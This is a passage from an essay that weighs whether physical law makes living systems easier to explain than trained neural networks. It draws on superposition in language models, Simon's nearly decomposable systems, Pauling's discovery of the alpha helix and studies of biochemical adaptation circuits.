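# Do missing physical constraints make neural networks harder to explain than living things?

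## The argument that physical law makes biology easier to explain than neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers and still not know how it does the task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), they work on the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand and that careful reverse engineering can uncover. Biologists have long worked successfully on much the same belief about cells and organs.

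One argument holds that physical limits make living things easier to explain than neural networks. Living things have to obey chemistry, live on a limited supply of energy and fit into a limited space. These limits rule out most of the ways a cell or a brain could work, before anybody does an experiment. They don't apply to the computation in a network, so it may divide its work in ways that match no human concept. The argument bears on how researchers can get from what they observe inside a model to a mechanistic explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) says that the field's attention is moving from the observations themselves to this question, and that neuroscience faces the same difficulties of inference.

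### Mechanisms, constraints and decompositions

A mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that together they produce some phenomenon. This is close to the minimal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), which adds that every mechanism is a mechanism of something. A decomposition divides a system into parts whose separate roles explain what the whole does. Sawing a watch into cubes is not a decomposition in this sense, because the cubes don't have roles that explain how the watch works. The right decomposition also depends on the question. Biologists divide the heart into chambers and valves to explain how it pumps, but into pacemaker tissue and conducting fibres to explain its rhythm. A role can also be spread across a system. Biologists usually start by assuming that each role is carried out in one place, and sometimes have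 to give up that assumption.

A constraint is a condition that rules out some otherwise possible structures or explanations. It is physical if it comes from physics, chemistry, energy supply or space, rather than from a task or a designer.

A physical constraint helped scientists discover how cells make proteins. *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (Darden, 2002) describes how biochemists in the 1950s reasoned backwards from the finished protein, a chain of amino acids joined by strong covalent bonds. Forming such bonds takes energy, so the step just before had to involve a high-energy intermediate. The biochemists isolated one and were surprised to find RNA attached to it. Molecular biologists were meanwhile reasoning forwards from DNA, whose bases pair up because of their shapes and weak charges, and the two groups' accounts joined partway through the mechanism. The biochemists could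 infer from chemistry that an intermediate had to exist, but their reaction schemes had no place for the RNA, which they found only by experiment. Darden calls such strategies "compiled hindsight", meaning that scientists could have reasoned this way whether or not they did.

### What a trained network contains

A network turns its input, say a piece of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In a simple layer the computation is

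a = σ(Wx + b),

where x is the incoming list, W is a table of numbers, b is a list of constants, and σ is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero. Each entry of a belongs to one neuron. The numbers in W and b are the weights, which training sets and which then stay fixed. The numbers in a are the activations, which change with every input. Training works by gradient descent: the procedure measures the network's error on examples, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. Nobody decides what any particular neuron is to do.

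A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) count as features only properties that most humans would recognise. This narrower definition suits their experiments, which look for features that people can name in advance, but it doesn't suit the present question because it rules out by definition any feature without a human counterpart. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) leave open whether such features exist. They compare features to subatomic particles, unseen things that researchers have to posit and then discover.

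A neural network often has too many features for each to have its own neuron, so it stores them in superposition, that is, with overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can store three features with the directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which lie 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1 and the other readings are −½, which the non-linear function can reset to zero. When the first two are present together, each has a reading of ½ instead of 1. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is zero.

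Superposition therefore suits features that seldom occur together. If features occur independently, each with probability p, the gain from representing one more is proportional to p, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, whereas the chance that a given pair coincides is only p². At p = 1/100, a pair coincides on average once in ten thousand inputs. The drawback of superposition is that it produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a model with a hundred neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Hardly any text is both, so the rest of the model can use context to distinguish them, but a person who looks at one such neuron alone will be puzzled.

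A privileged basis is a set of axes, such as single neurons, that a network's design encourages its features to align with. In a layer of neurons, the encouragement comes from the non-linear function σ. Without σ, one could rotate all the activations in the layer, apply the reverse rotation to the weights of the next layer, and get exactly the same behaviour, so the individual axes would mean nothing. σ prevents this because its effect depends on the axes. For example, a function that resets negative numbers to zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Individual neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for features, though superposition can still fill them with unrelated ones. Other parts of a language model, notably the running total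 to which every layer adds its output, have no such non-linear step, so there is no reason to expect their axes to mean anything.

### The premises

The argument from physical law then has three premises and a conclusion, which is itself a premise in any further case against interpretability.

1. Physical law narrows the range of possible biological mechanisms.
2. That narrowing is a main reason why biology is legible, that is, open to an explanation that people can follow and use to predict the effect of interventions.
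3. Trained networks lack this narrowing.
4. So a network may settle on a decomposition that has no human counterpart.

Few people would deny the first premise outright, but its importance depends on how much physical law narrows the range of possible mechanisms. The premise would lend the argument little support if biologists applied all the physics they had to an organ and were still left with many different mechanisms that could each produce the same behaviour.

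The second claim, about why biology succeeded, can be false even if the first is true. Biologists may instead understand organisms because they already know many of the parts from other organisms, have a good idea of what an organ is for, or can use one animal as a guide to another through common descent. Systems that obey every law of physics but still baffle people would also be evidence against the second claim.

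*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) defends something close to both premises. It argues that a few biological details, above all that neural activity cannot be negative and that energy is scarce, limit the algorithms the brain can use and may make it more interpretable than people often think. But it also argues that the task, the behaviour and the network architecture do much to limit the algorithm, and it notes that the same two details make artificial networks easier to interpret. If so, such constraints help whatever their source, and a designer can impose them on a machine.

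An essay on biology and machine learning at Nintil argues that neural networks are easier to explain than living things, because a network's units are simple and all alike, its wiring diagram is known, and researchers can run any experiment they want on it, whereas cells differ from one another and behave differently in a dish than in an organ. All of this is true, but it concerns access. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume that researchers have complete access to a network, which they compare to a biologist knowing the precise reactions in every cell of the body, and they still find that understanding does not follow from it. Access makes it easy to test a proposed decomposition of a network, but it does not guarantee that any decomposition would be simple enough for people to grasp.

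The third premise is true if it means only that energy and chemistry do not shape what a network computes. The chips obey physics, but the same weights define the same function on any chip that does the arithmetic correctly. However, the argument works only if nothing else narrows the possibilities for networks to a similar degree. Evidence that a training penalty such as weight decay selects one solution among many would count against that stronger claim.

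The conclusion does not follow deductively, because removing a constraint permits strange decompositions but does not produce them. It would be evidence against the conclusion if networks, without being steered, repeatedly learned features that people recognise or that brains use. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) stresses how odd it is that networks and brains agree. Evolution, development and strict metabolic budgets shaped brains, while gradient descent with abundant computing power shaped networks, yet their representations show measurable alignment. A sceptic can reply that both deal with similar images and tasks. The paper answers that such different histories would be unlikely to lead to the same solution unless some shared constraint selected it. Even if this is right, an overall similarity between representations does not establish a shared decomposition, since two systems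 can agree about which pictures resemble each other but compare them in quite different ways.

### Why some complex systems come apart into pieces

The best account of how physical structure could lead to understanding comes from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that very many complex systems of all kinds are hierarchies, made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own. In such systems, interactions within a subsystem are usually much stronger than those between subsystems. Simon called systems with this property nearly decomposable.

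His illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature but the rooms still differ, and after a few days the whole building is at one temperature. If we write the rates of heat flow between cubicles as a table, with the cubicles of each room next to one another, the large entries all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than some small number ε. In the short run, each subsystem (here, a room) behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough.

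In chemistry, for example, a covalent bond takes about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole to break and a hydrogen bond about 10. Ionic bonds generally fall between the two, and van der Waals forces are weaker still. If we ignore bonds weaker than a threshold ε, set a little below the strength of a covalent bond, a table of bond strengths between atoms separates into blocks, each of which is a molecule. A chemist studying how two large molecules interact can then mostly ignore the interactions between each atom of one and each atom of the other. Here the laws of physics both exclude possibilities and provide a way to divide the system into parts.

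Another of Simon's examples shows how much that helps. A safe has a lock with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100¹⁰ combinations, so a burglar who tries them blindly will need fifty billion billion trials on average. Suppose the safe is defective, and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can then solve each dial separately in about fifty trials, and open the safe after about five hundred.

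Variations on Simon's example show that excluding candidates helps much less than being able to test the parts separately. Suppose that instead of a click the burglar gets a reliable tip that rules out 99 of every 100 combinations. That still leaves a million million million to try. Now suppose the dials click only in pairs, when both are right. Each pair has 10,000 settings and takes about 5,000 trials, so the safe opens after about 25,000, which is feasible. If the dials click only in two groups of five, it takes about ten billion. The benefit of testing parts separately therefore depends on the size of the largest group that has to be right all at once. Premise 1 covers only exclusion. For premise 2 to hold, physical law must either exclude candidates on an enormous scale or, as with the bonds, also break the problem into parts.

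Simon's explanation for why complex things in nature are built from stable parts is only partly about physics. He imagined two watchmakers whose watches have a thousand parts each. One builds them from stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other has to start again whenever he is interrupted. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred at each part, the second needs about four thousand times as long per watch. Complex things that form through stable intermediate stages get built sooner, so they are the ones we find. Physics determines which molecules hold together, but the argument works for any search in which partial success can survive, and Simon applied it to proving theorems and building empires. The absence of chemistry doesn't settle whether gradient descent is such a search.

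Simon most helps the argument from physical law when he warns that any important systems that are complex without being hierarchic may to a considerable extent escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would require tracking more detailed interactions than we can remember or compute. He thought it was at least half the truth that we understand the world because it is hierarchic, but he allowed that it may look hierarchic to us because we miss the parts that aren't. This doubt weakens premise 2, because the part of biology we understand may be the part that biologists chose to study because they could separate it into components.

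A neural network resembles the kind of system Simon warned about in one respect, which is that its table of weights contains no distances. He observed that physical and biological hierarchies are usually visible in space because strong interaction generally requires closeness, although nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions at a distance. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a set of informal notes by an interpretability researcher, points out that biologists' methods for finding recurring patterns of connection in gene networks mostly rely on connections being few, which they aren't by default in a neural network. Still, the notes report that one recurring pattern can simplify circuits in the early layers of image-recognition networks by as much as fifty times. Simon also acknowledged that a system's structure may become clear only after someone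 describes it in different terms. A network whose neurons are heavily entangled might be nearly decomposable into features, if researchers can find the right directions.

### Constraints that guide a search and constraints that explain

*Constraint-Based Reasoning for Search and Explanation* (Green and Jones, 2016) distinguishes how a constraint limits what a system can do from how it makes some things possible. A rigid skeleton, for example, restricts how a body bends and also lets it stand upright. Some constraints are natural, like the skeleton's rigidity. Others are formal, which means that scientists impose them on their models, often to approximate a natural constraint.

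Some constraints only guide the search for an explanation. Cells in an animal can kill themselves in an orderly way, and experiments had not settled whether certain proteins trigger this process directly or only by disabling its inhibitors. One research group reasoned that a real cell's switch must keep working when conditions vary, so it counted how often a simplified version of each model showed four characteristic features of the switch at randomly chosen parameter values. The direct model showed them for 316 of 3,000 sets of values, and the indirect model for 31. This is a reason to work on the direct model first, but it doesn't explain how a cell dies, and it depends on the assumption that the switch is robust.

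The same kind of filter can also lead to a new hypothesis. Another group simulated more than 66,000 possible versions of the protein network that lays out the body plan of a fruit-fly embryo. They discarded every version in which halving a gene's dose changed the level of the key signalling protein by more than 10 per cent, which left 198. The remaining versions shared a pattern that suggested an inhibitor carries the protein to its place, and later experiments confirmed this.

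Other constraints are themselves explanations. The speed at which gases diffuse, the energy an animal of a certain size needs and the oxygen available in its surroundings leave only a narrow range of workable ways to breathe. These limits explain why animals breathe as they do, whatever the molecular details in each species. Green and Jones regard such explanations as a complement to mechanistic ones, which describe how a particular animal breathes rather than why so many animals breathe in similar ways.

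Breathing is a good case for premise 2 because its limits are physical. The dying cell and the fly embryo are not, because the possible explanations were narrowed by a performance requirement, that the system must keep working when its parts vary. Before that requirement was applied, chemistry had already narrowed the options to two models for the cell and tens of thousands of simulated versions for the embryo. The explanatory constraint that Green and Jones discuss at most length, a feedback principle in swimming bacteria, comes from control engineering, and the biologists who identified it expected to find it in jet aeroplanes too. Neural networks also have to perform, so if performance requirements do much of the narrowing in biology, they should help narrow explanations of networks too.

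### The comparison and a reply to it

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues compare neural networks with organisms to address why anyone should expect to interpret a network fully. They concede that nothing pushes gradient descent to learn representations that humans can read, and note that the same was true of natural selection. But organisms must use limited energy and space efficiently, carry their genetic material in DNA and RNA, and do their work with proteins that fit together into circuits. They argue that these constraints give insight into how organisms function and create common motifs that biologists can reverse-engineer.

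Gurnee and colleagues reply that networks also face a complex task under significant constraints, including the number of parameters, the non-linearities, the weight norm (the overall size of the weights) and the limits that an architecture sets on the algorithms it can represent. Researchers should therefore be able to uncover principles and motifs in networks too. Gurnee and colleagues use the comparison with biology to support interpretability, and they believe that people can fully interpret networks with an effort comparable to the one that biology took. They admit, however, that most of the mechanistic work up to 2023 dealt with small or toy models.

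The reply only partly answers premise 3. It shows that networks have constraints, but a constraint can make a system harder to explain. Networks have too few neurons to give every feature its own, which leads to superposition, where features share neurons. These authors call superposition perhaps the most significant obstacle to interpreting neurons in language models. Non-linearities have the opposite effect, because they make it possible for individual neurons to be meaningful. Whether constraining the weight norm makes networks easier or harder to explain is an empirical question. Constraints in biology also have mixed effects. Scarcity of energy may favour tidy circuits, but it may equally favour parts that each do several jobs.

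### Concepts that people lack and concepts that people cannot have

The argument's conclusion refers to decompositions with no human counterpart, which can mean two things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish them. Let C_M be the set of concepts that a machine uses and C_H the set that a human interpreter understands. If everything in C_M is also in C_H, the interpreter can understand the machine's concepts at once. The set C_M \ C_H contains the concepts that the machine has and the human does not. People could acquire some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation, and these are best called novel concepts. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the model's computation but which people cannot come to understand.

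On the milder reading of the conclusion, networks contain novel concepts, which would be inconvenient, but biology had to invent its vocabulary too. On the stronger reading, networks contain alien concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that if such concepts are present and important, the whole project of interpretability may be fundamentally flawed. They do not claim that any exist. They conjecture that there are few or no important alien concepts and develop this into a principle of explanatory optimism, but they offer no argument that the conjecture is true. Their definition of alien concepts also does not mention physical law, and attributing such concepts to its absence would be a further step that they do not take.

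Novel and alien concepts are hard to tell apart in practice. If someone learns a strange concept and can use it to predict what the network will do, the concept was novel. If everyone fails, it may be alien, but the explanations may also have been poor, or nobody may have tried for long enough. It is therefore much easier to show that a concept is not alien than to show that it is. The informal notes on biology and deep learning call interpretability a kind of "alien biology", but they use "alien" in the looser sense of unfamiliar, and they report that the same features and circuits recur across models.

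Nine cases test the premises: three from biology, one from hardware and images evolved by computer, and five from artificial networks. They differ in how well people came to understand the system and in which constraints shaped it, from all those of chemistry to only the task and the training procedure. Some heavily constrained systems were hard to explain, while some lightly constrained ones turned out to be explainable. Such cases can separate the effect of physical law from that of other things that make a system easier to explain.

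## How bond geometry revealed the protein helix

The alpha helix, a coil found in many proteins, is the best evidence that physical law can rule out most candidate structures in biology before anyone has seen the real one. Its discoverers worked it out from the geometry of chemical bonds and published it even though the best-known X-ray measurement did not match it.

Each link in a protein's chain of amino acids, called a residue, has the same backbone of a nitrogen atom, a carbon atom that carries a side chain (the alpha carbon), and a second carbon atom with an oxygen attached. Only the side chains differ. The backbone can turn about some of its bonds, so a chain with a given chemical formula could take an enormous number of shapes. The main clue to the real shape came from keratin, the protein of wool, horn and nails. As Perutz recounts in *I Wish I'd Made You Angry Earlier*, the physicist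 William Astbury found that keratin scatters X-rays in a simple pattern, which indicated that something in it repeats every 5.1 ångströms (Å, ten-millionths of a millimetre) along the fibre. When Astbury stretched the fibres in steam, the spacing changed to 3.4 Å. He concluded that the chains are straight in the stretched fibre and folded or coiled in the ordinary one.

### Two attempts at the same chain

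Lawrence Bragg, John Kendrew and Max Perutz, at Cambridge, published a survey of possible chains in 1950. They described about twenty structures, none of them correct, according to Hargittai and Hargittai in *Structural helix*. One came very close, a helix with the right pattern of internal bonds but exactly four residues per turn. The team discarded it after comparing it with X-ray data from haemoglobin and myoglobin, and cautiously preferred a folded, non-helical chain that Astbury had proposed. In his referee's report (1950), Astbury recommended the paper for publication.

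A year later, in *The Structure of Proteins*, Pauling, Corey and Branson (1951) found the right helix. They called their arguments essentially similar to the earlier ones, but they applied the chemistry more strictly.

Pauling and his colleagues first required that the peptide bond, which links one residue to the next, be flat. The Cambridge team had not used this constraint. The bond joins a carbon to a nitrogen, and chemists usually draw it as a single bond, which could turn freely. But the carbon shares a double bond between its oxygen and the nitrogen. The peptide bond's measured length, 1.32 Å, corresponds to nearly 50 per cent double-bond character, which makes it resist twisting. Turning it by 10 degrees would take about 1 kilocalorie per mole, so Pauling's team excluded every chain with a twist there. That left two bonds per residue free to turn.

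The bond lengths and angles also had to match those in simpler substances. Pauling and his colleagues had spent years measuring them in crystals of amino acids and small peptides, and they assumed the values would be the same in a protein. This ruled out chains that would fit together only with a slightly stretched bond or widened angle.

The third requirement was that every nitrogen form a hydrogen bond, a weak attraction between the hydrogen on one residue's nitrogen and the oxygen of another. Each bond stabilizes the chain by about 8 kilocalories per mole, so a chain without them would be very unstable. Pauling and colleagues required the nitrogen to be 2.72 Å from the oxygen, with the hydrogen pointing within 30 degrees of it. In Astbury's folded chain, only a third of the groups that could form such bonds within the chain do so.

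Finally, they assumed that all residues are equivalent apart from their side chains. Pauling remembered from a mathematics course 25 years earlier that the most general way to move an asymmetric object onto an equivalent one is to rotate it about an axis and slide it along that axis. Repeating this operation produces a helix. Unlike the other requirements, the assumption of equivalence doesn't come from chemistry, since the laws of bonding don't require a chain with varied side chains to be regular. *High-Resolution Crystal Structures of Protein Helices Reconciled with Three-Centered Hydrogen Bonds* (2015) lists it among the model's critical assumptions. In Green and Jones's terms, it is a formal constraint, which the scientists imposed to make the problem manageable.

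Exactly five helices met all the conditions except the one on the direction of the hydrogen bond. They turn by 165, 120, 108, 97.2 and 70.1 degrees per residue. In the first three, the hydrogen doesn't point towards the oxygen it should bond to, but in the last two its direction is off by only about 10 and 25 degrees. These two have about 3.7 and 5.1 residues per turn, and the one with 3.7 is the alpha helix.

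### Why a whole number misled the Cambridge team

Bragg's team had considered in detail only helices with a whole number of residues per turn. Crystallographers readily make this assumption because a crystal can repeat in space only if its rotational symmetry is twofold, threefold, fourfold or sixfold. A single chain does not have this restriction. The fit between nearby residues holds the helix together, and that fit is the same whether or not some residue ends up exactly above another. The physicist Horace Crane had seen this by sticking matchboxes together, each to the next in the same way, which makes a helix that need not have a whole number of boxes per turn.

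The number of residues per turn depends mainly on the angle between the bonds at the alpha carbon. Pauling and Corey (1951), in *Atomic Coordinates and Structure Factors for Two Helical Configurations of Polypeptide Chains*, calculated 3.60 residues for an angle of 108.9 degrees and 3.67 for 110.8. If the trend continued linearly, four residues would need an angle of nearly 120 degrees. Pauling and Corey took 110 degrees as the best value and regarded a change of one degree as taking little energy. A four-residue turn therefore strains the chain, which is easy to overlook if one treats bond lengths and angles as approximate. The Cambridge team did so, and also assumed that each turn held a whole number of residues. Strict geometry would have exposed the problem with that assumption, and they could have found the right helix by dropping it and applying strict geometry.

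A constraint helps only if it is true. The flatness of the peptide bond and the rule that each turn of the helix must contain a whole number of amino acids both narrowed the search, but the whole-number rule was false and excluded the right structure.

### The X-ray evidence

The refined alpha helix has 3.6 residues per turn. Each residue rises 1.50 Å along the axis, so a turn rises 5.40 Å, and the structure repeats exactly every 18 residues, which make five turns and span 27 Å. Astbury's pattern indicated 5.1 Å per turn, but Pauling proposed the helix despite the mismatch. He and Francis Crick later independently explained that the helices in keratin coil slightly to pack together, which shortens the repeat along the fibre.

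A helix that rises 1.50 Å per residue should produce an X-ray reflection at that spacing, which nobody had reported. A helix with four residues in each 5.4 Å turn would produce one at 1.35 Å instead. The 1.50 Å reflection appears when the fibre is at a suitable angle to the beam. According to the University of Barcelona's account, Perutz was so angry on seeing Pauling's structure that he soon checked his own experiment, tilted a hair and found the reflection.

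Cochran and Crick (1952), in *Evidence for the Pauling-Corey α-Helix in Synthetic Polypeptides*, tested the whole diffraction pattern. A helix scatters X-rays into rows of spots. If 18 residues make five turns, the row with number l receives contributions only from whole numbers n that satisfy

l = 5n + 18m,

where m is any whole number. A contribution with a large n, positive or negative, is negligible in the part of the pattern that the photograph covers, so a row should be visible only if some small n solves the equation. Row 5 has the solution n = 1 and row 18 has n = 0, and both appear at medium strength. For row 1 the smallest solution is n = −7, and the row is missing. In the first 28 rows, the photograph showed only those with a solution no larger than 4 in size.

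The material was a synthetic chain of one repeated amino acid, so the assumption that all residues are equivalent holds almost exactly. According to Dunitz (2001), in *Pauling's Left-Handed α-Helix*, the first direct proof that natural proteins contain alpha helices did not come until 1960, when Kendrew and co-workers mapped myoglobin in enough detail to follow the chain.

That map also showed which way the helix winds, which the geometry had left open. Pauling and colleagues expected either the right-handed or the left-handed helix to be more stable for natural amino acids, but did not say which. They drew it winding left, with amino acids that were mirror images of the natural ones. For the next decade, energy estimates were too crude to settle the direction. In myoglobin, every stretch of alpha helix wound to the right. Pauling had hoped that the other surviving candidate, with 5.1 residues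 per turn, would turn up in proteins, but it did not, apparently because its atoms leave a gap along the axis. Bond geometry therefore reduced an enormous number of shapes to a handful, and observation showed which of those occur in proteins.

### The Ramachandran plot

The Indian physicist G. N. Ramachandran and his co-workers generalized this reasoning in *Stereochemistry of polypeptide chain configurations* (1963). Because the peptide bond is flat, the backbone at each residue can turn only about the two bonds that meet at the alpha carbon. The angle φ measures the turn about the bond to the nitrogen, and ψ measures the turn about the bond to the next backbone carbon. Every possible local shape of the backbone is a point on a square map with φ on one axis and ψ on the other.

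To find out which points are possible, they took a small molecule that imitates one residue and the beginnings of its neighbours, and treated its atoms as hard balls. A pair of angles is allowed if

d(i, j) ≥ d_min(i, j)

for every pair of atoms i and j whose separation depends on the angles, where d is their distance at those angles and d_min is the least distance at which crystals of simple compounds show such atoms. A carbon and an oxygen, for example, must normally be 2.80 Å apart, or 2.70 Å at the very least.

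*Half a century of Ramachandran plots* (2013) gives the open share of the map as about one quarter, but the figure depends on how close atoms are allowed to come to each other. In *Stereochemical Criteria for Polypeptide and Protein Chain Conformations*, Ramakrishnan and Ramachandran (1965) calculated that, with a bond angle of 110 degrees at the alpha carbon, 7.7 per cent of the map is open under the normal distances and 20.3 per cent under the minimum ones. At 115 degrees, the figure for the minimum distances rises to 24.2 per cent. Much more of the map is open to glycine, which has only a hydrogen atom in place of a side chain. At 110 degrees, its figures are 45.1 per cent under the normal distances and 57.4 per cent under the minimum ones.

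Real proteins mostly stay within the allowed regions of the Ramachandran map. *Half a century of Ramachandran plots* cites an estimate that only 0.3 per cent of residues lie in forbidden zones. That number depends on where the boundaries are drawn, and some regions once considered forbidden turned out to contain stable turns of the chain. Strained angles tend to occur at places that matter for the protein's function. Treating atoms as hard balls does not explain everything about the chain, since at a bond angle of 110 degrees it permits the left-handed alpha helix, which proteins hardly ever form.

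Ramakrishnan and Ramachandran checked the angles in steps of 10 degrees, which makes 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs. The looser limits allow about 263 of them. If each residue in a chain of 100 can take any allowed pair, the fraction of shapes allowed is 0.203¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁹, but that still leaves 263¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴², shapes. (The true number is smaller because neighbouring residues restrict one another.) Simon's example of the safe has the same difficulty, since ruling out nearly all the combinations still leaves far too many to try. Pauling made the search feasible by assuming that the helix is regular, with the same angles at every residue, so he had to find one pair instead of a hundred. The physical constraints made his answer reliable.

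### Pauling's triple helix

In November 1952 Pauling applied the same approach to DNA. Hager (1995) describes in *The Triple Helix* how Pauling estimated from the density of the material that each unit of a chain takes up about a third of the 3.4 Å repeat in Astbury's X-ray photographs. Three chains wound round each other would explain that. He put the phosphate groups of all three in the middle and the bases, which vary in size, on the outside. The phosphates did not fit, so he squeezed and distorted them until they nearly did, and he proposed that hydrogen bonds between them held the chains together. He and Corey submitted a paper on 31 December.

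The model broke an elementary rule of chemistry. Under the conditions in a cell, phosphate groups lose the hydrogen atoms that Pauling's bonds required and become negatively charged. Nothing would have held the core together, and its charges would have pushed it apart. James Watson and Crick, who received the manuscript in Cambridge, confirmed this in Pauling's own textbook, *General Chemistry*. In *A structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (1953), which proposed the double helix, they objected that it was unclear what forces would hold Pauling's structure together. They also objected, as Fermat's Library's *Molecular Structure of Nucleic Acids* explains, that some of its atoms were too close to each other.

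Chemistry did narrow the possibilities for DNA, since it excluded the triple helix whether or not Pauling noticed. But his failure suggests that such limits aren't enough to lead a skilled person to the right answer. Before publishing the alpha helix, Pauling's laboratory had measured its parts to a hundredth of an ångström, and he and Corey had spent much of two years refining models. For DNA, nobody had a precise structure of even one nucleotide, the unit of the chain, and Astbury's photographs mixed two forms of the molecule. Pauling had also been right to publish the alpha helix despite a measurement that didn't seem to fit, which according to Hager strengthened his faith in the method. When the phosphates wouldn't fit in his DNA model, he treated the problem as a detail.

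Watson and Crick also had information that bond geometry couldn't supply. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had found that two of the bases, adenine and thymine, occur in roughly equal amounts, as do guanine and cytosine. He had told Pauling this in 1947, but Pauling ignored it. The finding gave Watson and Crick the clue that the bases pair up inside the molecule.

### How far the reasoning reaches

Pauling worked under the same physical laws when he failed as when he succeeded. In the 1930s he already knew that the peptide bond was flat or nearly so, but he still failed to find the helix. He decided that he needed better measurements of the building blocks, and when he returned to the problem in 1948 he also assumed that the residues were equivalent. His method requires a list of parts and their dimensions. Those dimensions can be measured in small molecules because a bond in a protein has nearly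 the same length and angles as the same bond in a peptide of two residues. If the parts changed a great deal with their surroundings, years of measuring small crystals would have revealed little about the protein in hair.

The reasoning also didn't extend from the helix to the whole protein. *The Anatomy and Taxonomy of Protein Structures* lists the models scientists had proposed before the first X-ray structures: geometric cages, repeating zigzags, and uniform arrays of parallel rods. These models were simple and extremely regular, so the first, blurred picture of myoglobin in 1958 came as a shock. Myoglobin contained helices, but they were packed together in a complicated way that nobody had deduced. Treating residues as equivalent had made the helix easy to find, but that equivalence doesn't hold across a whole folded protein.

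Even a correct structure may reveal little about function. Pauling and colleagues expected to find the alpha helix in hair, muscle and haemoglobin, which do different jobs, so its presence in a protein cannot explain what the protein does. While working on DNA, Pauling saw his job as finding the structure and expected its biological importance to emerge afterwards. With the correct structure it partly did, because the pairing of the bases suggested how the molecule could be copied. But many mechanisms share the alpha helix, and biologists have to explain those mechanisms by other means, including asking what a system must be able to do.

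Pauling also assumed that there was a structure to find. In a 1936 passage that Today in Science History reproduces, he and the biochemist Alfred Mirsky attributed the specific properties of proteins in their natural state to "uniquely defined configurations", and the loss of those properties to the loss of such a configuration. Biologists now know that many proteins, and long stretches of others, function without a fixed shape in the cell. Collisions between atoms limit the angles in these disordered chains too, but the chains keep moving among a great many of the shapes that those limits allow.

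## How few biochemical circuits can adapt to a lasting signal

Biologists can also narrow down how a system might work by asking what it must be able to do. Adaptation is a useful test of this approach because it has an exact definition. A system adapts if it responds to a change in a signal and then returns to its starting level of output while the signal stays at its new value. For example, when we walk indoors from bright sunlight, everything looks dim at first, but within about 15 minutes our eyes become more sensitive and objects look bright again. Only two kinds of circuit can adapt reliably, so biologists can narrow down a cell's mechanism by learning that it adapts.

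### How a bacterium finds food

The standard example is chemotaxis, the way bacteria such as *Escherichia coli* move towards food. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that a bacterium is too small to compare the concentration of an attractant at two places at once, so it swims for about a second at a time while its receptors respond to whether the concentration is rising. The bacterium tends to keep swimming in the same direction if the concentration is rising, and is otherwise more likely to tumble for a tenth of a second and set off in a new, random direction.

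This works across background concentrations spanning five orders of magnitude, because the tumbling rate returns to its usual level once the concentration stops changing. Without adaptation, a high background concentration would keep the tumbling rate at its minimum, and the bacterium could not respond to further increases.

### A search through every three-enzyme circuit

Ma, Trusina and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Network Topologies that Can Achieve Biochemical Adaptation*, searched for all three-enzyme circuits that can adapt. Enzyme A receives the input, C gives the output, and B can play any regulating role. Each enzyme can act on itself and on the other two, so there are nine possible links, each activating, inhibiting or absent. That gives 3⁹ = 19,683 possible circuits. In 3,645, no path leads from input to output, which left 16,038 to test.

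Each enzyme in the model has a fixed total amount, set to 1, and switches between an active and an inactive form. If A activates B, then active B forms at the rate

k · A · (1 − B) / ((1 − B) + K),

where A and B stand for the active amounts. This is the Michaelis–Menten formula, a standard description of how enzymes work. If there is much more inactive B than K, the fraction is close to 1 and A works at full speed however much B there is. Biochemists then call the enzyme saturated. If there is much less, the rate is proportional to the amount of inactive B. Similar terms describe the inhibiting links.

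A wiring doesn't fix the values of k and K, so Ma and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of values for each one and simulated about 160 million circuits in all. In most simulations they raised the input by 20 per cent and kept it there. They then measured two things:

sensitivity = largest relative change in output / relative change in input

precision = relative change in input / lasting relative change in output

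A circuit passed if its sensitivity was above 1 and its precision above 10, meaning that after a 20 per cent step in the input, the output had to move by more than 20 per cent and then settle within 2 per cent of its starting level. Only about one circuit in 10,000 passed. In the great majority, the output moved to a new level and stayed there.

No two-enzyme circuit passed, nor did any three-enzyme circuit with only two links. With three links, eleven wirings could adapt for some parameter values. Among all 16,038 wirings, 395 passed with more than 10 of their 10,000 parameter sets, and Ma and colleagues counted these as robust. Each of the 395 belongs to one of two families.

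In 166 of them, B is a buffer in a negative feedback loop, so a change in the output alters B, which then pushes the output back. The other 229 contain an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the input affects the output along two paths, one raising it and the other lowering it. B keeps the two effects in proportion.

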